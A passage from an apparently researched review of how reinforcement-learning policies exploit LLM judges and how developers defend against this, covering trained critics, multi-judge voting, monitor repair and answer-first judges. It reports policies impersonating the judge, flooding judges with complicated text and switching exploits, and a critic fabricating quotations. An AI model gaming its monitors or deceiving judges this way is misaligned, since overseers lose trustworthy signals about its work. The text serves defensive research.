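In the remedies so far, the monitor has to find faults on its own. Kenton and colleagues added a critic that learns to argue against the policy, an idea that comes from debate. The critic intervenes when the monitor would otherwise accept a faulty answer.

Their policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they froze. The policy wrote a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem. The same model then acted as the critic and wrote a short attack on it. The judge read both, without seeing the correct answer, and voted eight times on whether the policy's final answer was right. If six votes went to the policy, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. Training updated the model in both roles. For comparison, the researchers also trained the policy on the judge's votes without a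 critic, and on the true answers.

| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.726 |
| Judge with critic | 0.747 |
| True answers | 0.773 |

Adding the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on true answers. The gain is only 2 percentage points and comes from three runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that the critic helped above 99 percent, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

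After the peak, the judge's verdicts without a critic became steadily less correlated with the truth, and the policy's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of the policy's solutions contained text impersonating the judge or the critic. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. A developer who doesn't have the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that holds its gains is worth more than the 2 points suggest.

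The critic can exploit the judge too. In early experiments, its attacks grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long arguments. Kenton and colleagues therefore penalized critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. This kept the contest balanced, but the limit may leave too little room to explain a subtle error. The researchers had also told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but its reward favored attacking every solution, and by late in training it rarely conceded that one was correct.

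The policy also took longer to reach its peak with this method, because half of each batch trains the critic and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. Less demanding alternatives didn't work. Using a critic that didn't learn during training was no better than using none, and asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster exploitation.

#### With a stronger judge

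The judge in this experiment solved about 67 percent of the problems. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the judge was the weaker model for most of training, and some of the benefit probably depends on that. Letting the policy answer the critic didn't help with the ordinary judge, but it did help when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words. They also cite Elasky and colleagues, who found that debate without training helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A critic built from a weak policy usually wouldn't be better at this than a much stronger judge.

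Other parts of the method could carry over. Confirming an error is easier than finding one, so even a weak critic could help a strong judge by pointing to the right line of a long solution. A strong judge should also be harder to mislead with false claims. The critic made up quotations from the solutions when it faced the weakened judge, which it easily swayed. If the judge checked such claims, developers might be able to relax the word limit. And because the critic learns throughout training, it can respond to new exploits as they appear, which a frozen monitor can't do however strong it is. Developers could also train the stronger model itself as the critic, though this would cost more. Kenton and colleagues' experiment doesn't test any of these possibilities.

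### Several judges at once

Requiring several judges to agree should lower the chance that a wrong answer gets through, if the judges make different mistakes. Zhou tested this with judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, accepting an answer only if all three did. The policy had trained against the Qwen judge alone. All three accepted 44 percent of its wrong answers before training and 55 percent after.

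When Zhou trained a policy against all three judges at once, the share of wrong answers that they jointly accepted rose from 41 to 73 percent. If the judges had erred independently, the share would have risen from about 24 to 47 percent. By the end of training, the Llama judge on its own accepted 57 percent, so adding the other two made almost no difference.

Zhou also proves a limit on combining judges. Suppose each judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks. Then training that makes wrong answers look more plausible can't lower the rate at which any judge accepts them. It also can't lower the combined acceptance rate under any voting rule where an extra vote in favor never turns an acceptance into a rejection. Avoiding this limit requires at least one judge that responds to something other than plausibility.

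Averaging scores has the same weakness. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a 4-billion-weight policy on the average of its own score and those of three frozen models from other families. The reward became smoother, but eventually it kept rising while accuracy on school mathematics fell. In Yue and Vance's experiment, a majority vote of five judges from different developers rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct answers about former states, about as many as a single judge. The two policies trained on that vote stopped giving 85 and 95 percent of the capitals they had known.

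### Repairing a monitor after an exploit

A developer who finds an exploit can change the monitor to reject it. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for language-model agents, reports that an agent in training learned to fill its actions with complicated text that overwhelmed the judge. The researchers added a general check on style and saw no further exploitation in their follow-up runs.

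That check applied to any task, which may be why it was enough. Lyu and colleagues blocked single patterns by rule, and their policies switched to others. KataGo's developers saw a similar result when they trained the program on known ring attacks. Wong and colleagues' specialized coding probe is more encouraging because it kept suppressing cheating in new runs, but they needed exact labels for the cheating to build it.

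Retraining a monitor for general accuracy can also make it easier to fool. After Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a verifier, it accepted 35 percent of the worthless answers that opened with a misleading claim, up from 22 percent.

Repeating the repair during training keeps the monitor closer to the policy's current outputs. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate software, describes WebRL, which trains its reward model on the policy's recent outputs. The survey still lists robustness under sustained training as an open problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) instead keeps the verifier fixed and uses audits to correct the reward. In its language-model experiment, the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell, and the correction reversed the trend. Audits require a trustworthy way to judge at least some outputs, which developers often lack.

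Finding a monitor's errors before training takes less effort than dealing with them after a policy has found them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) searches for faults in verifiers before training by adapting fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program many unusual inputs. Measuring exposure can then show which faults to repair first. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) notes that earlier repairs were manual and specific to one task, and proposes alternating between attacks and fixes. Such searches can miss an exploit that only a long training run would reach.

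### Judges that solve the problem first

Zhou's judge made little use of its ability to solve the school mathematics problems. Even when told to work out each one independently, it accepted 71.9 percent of the trained policy's wrong answers in a set of 128 problems. When Zhou required the same judge to write down its own answer before comparing the two, with the policy's answer still in view, the acceptance rate fell to 1.2 percent.

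The change removes most of the policy's influence over the verdict. If a judge reaches its own answer independently and accepts only exact matches, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Therefore

false acceptance rate ≤ 1 − judge's accuracy on the problems the policy got wrong

An accuracy of 93 percent sets the limit at 7 percent. The earlier rate of 71.9 percent was about ten times that limit, which shows that the judge was not working independently, regardless of its instructions.

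The method also held up when Zhou repeated the training with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, though the policy didn't get better at mathematics over the two short rounds. The approach worked too with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma policy and the much smaller Qwen3-4B as judge, which wrongly accepted about 0.5 percent.

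Huang and colleagues found that verifiers which reason before deciding are easier to fool than those which give a verdict directly, and suggest that the policy's text can steer the reasoning. This seems to conflict with having a judge commit to an answer before it compares, but both designs limit the policy's influence. A direct verdict involves less reasoning that the text could steer, and a judge that commits to an answer has already done its reasoning when it makes the comparison.

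Fixing the answer in advance can work even without a judge. Yue and Vance rewarded each model for giving the answer that most of its own samples agreed on before training, and for abstaining where the samples disagreed. On new questions, the models' average score was within 0.2 points out of 100 of the score from training with the answer key. They still named about nine in ten of the capitals that policies trained with a strict judge refused to name. The policy can't change a vote taken before training, but the vote will be wrong whenever most of the samples share a mistake.

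Solving the problem first is attractive for a stronger monitor because its lead in skill over the policy directly lowers the limit on false acceptances. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) similarly argues that a judge without a reference answer can grade only as well as it can solve, unless a simple check, such as checking the units, is enough. In Zhou's coding experiment, the 1.7-billion-weight judge lacked that skill, and making it commit to a solution first raised its overestimate of the programs it chose from 59 percentage points to 64. Committing first cut the 8-billion-weight judge's overestimate from 38 points to 23.

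Shared mistakes remain a risk even for a capable judge. Suppose the judge gets 30 percent of the four-option questions that the policy fails wrong too. If its errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would choose the policy's wrong answer on 10 percent of those questions. At the 60 percent agreement on wrong answers that Kim and colleagues measured, it would do so on 18 percent. Training could raise this share towards the 30 percent limit by rewarding the policy for giving the same wrong answers as the judge.

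The method also requires an answer that the judge can match, which rules out most essays, advice and long programs. Zhou suggests having the judge commit to grading criteria or tests in advance, but hasn't tried it. The survey of agents that act in software describes a system called ProRe, in which the evaluator checks the state of the live environment instead of relying on the agent's log. Another system, SmartSnap, trains the agent to collect evidence for a lightweight judge. This reduces the work of judging, but lets the agent choose what the judge sees.
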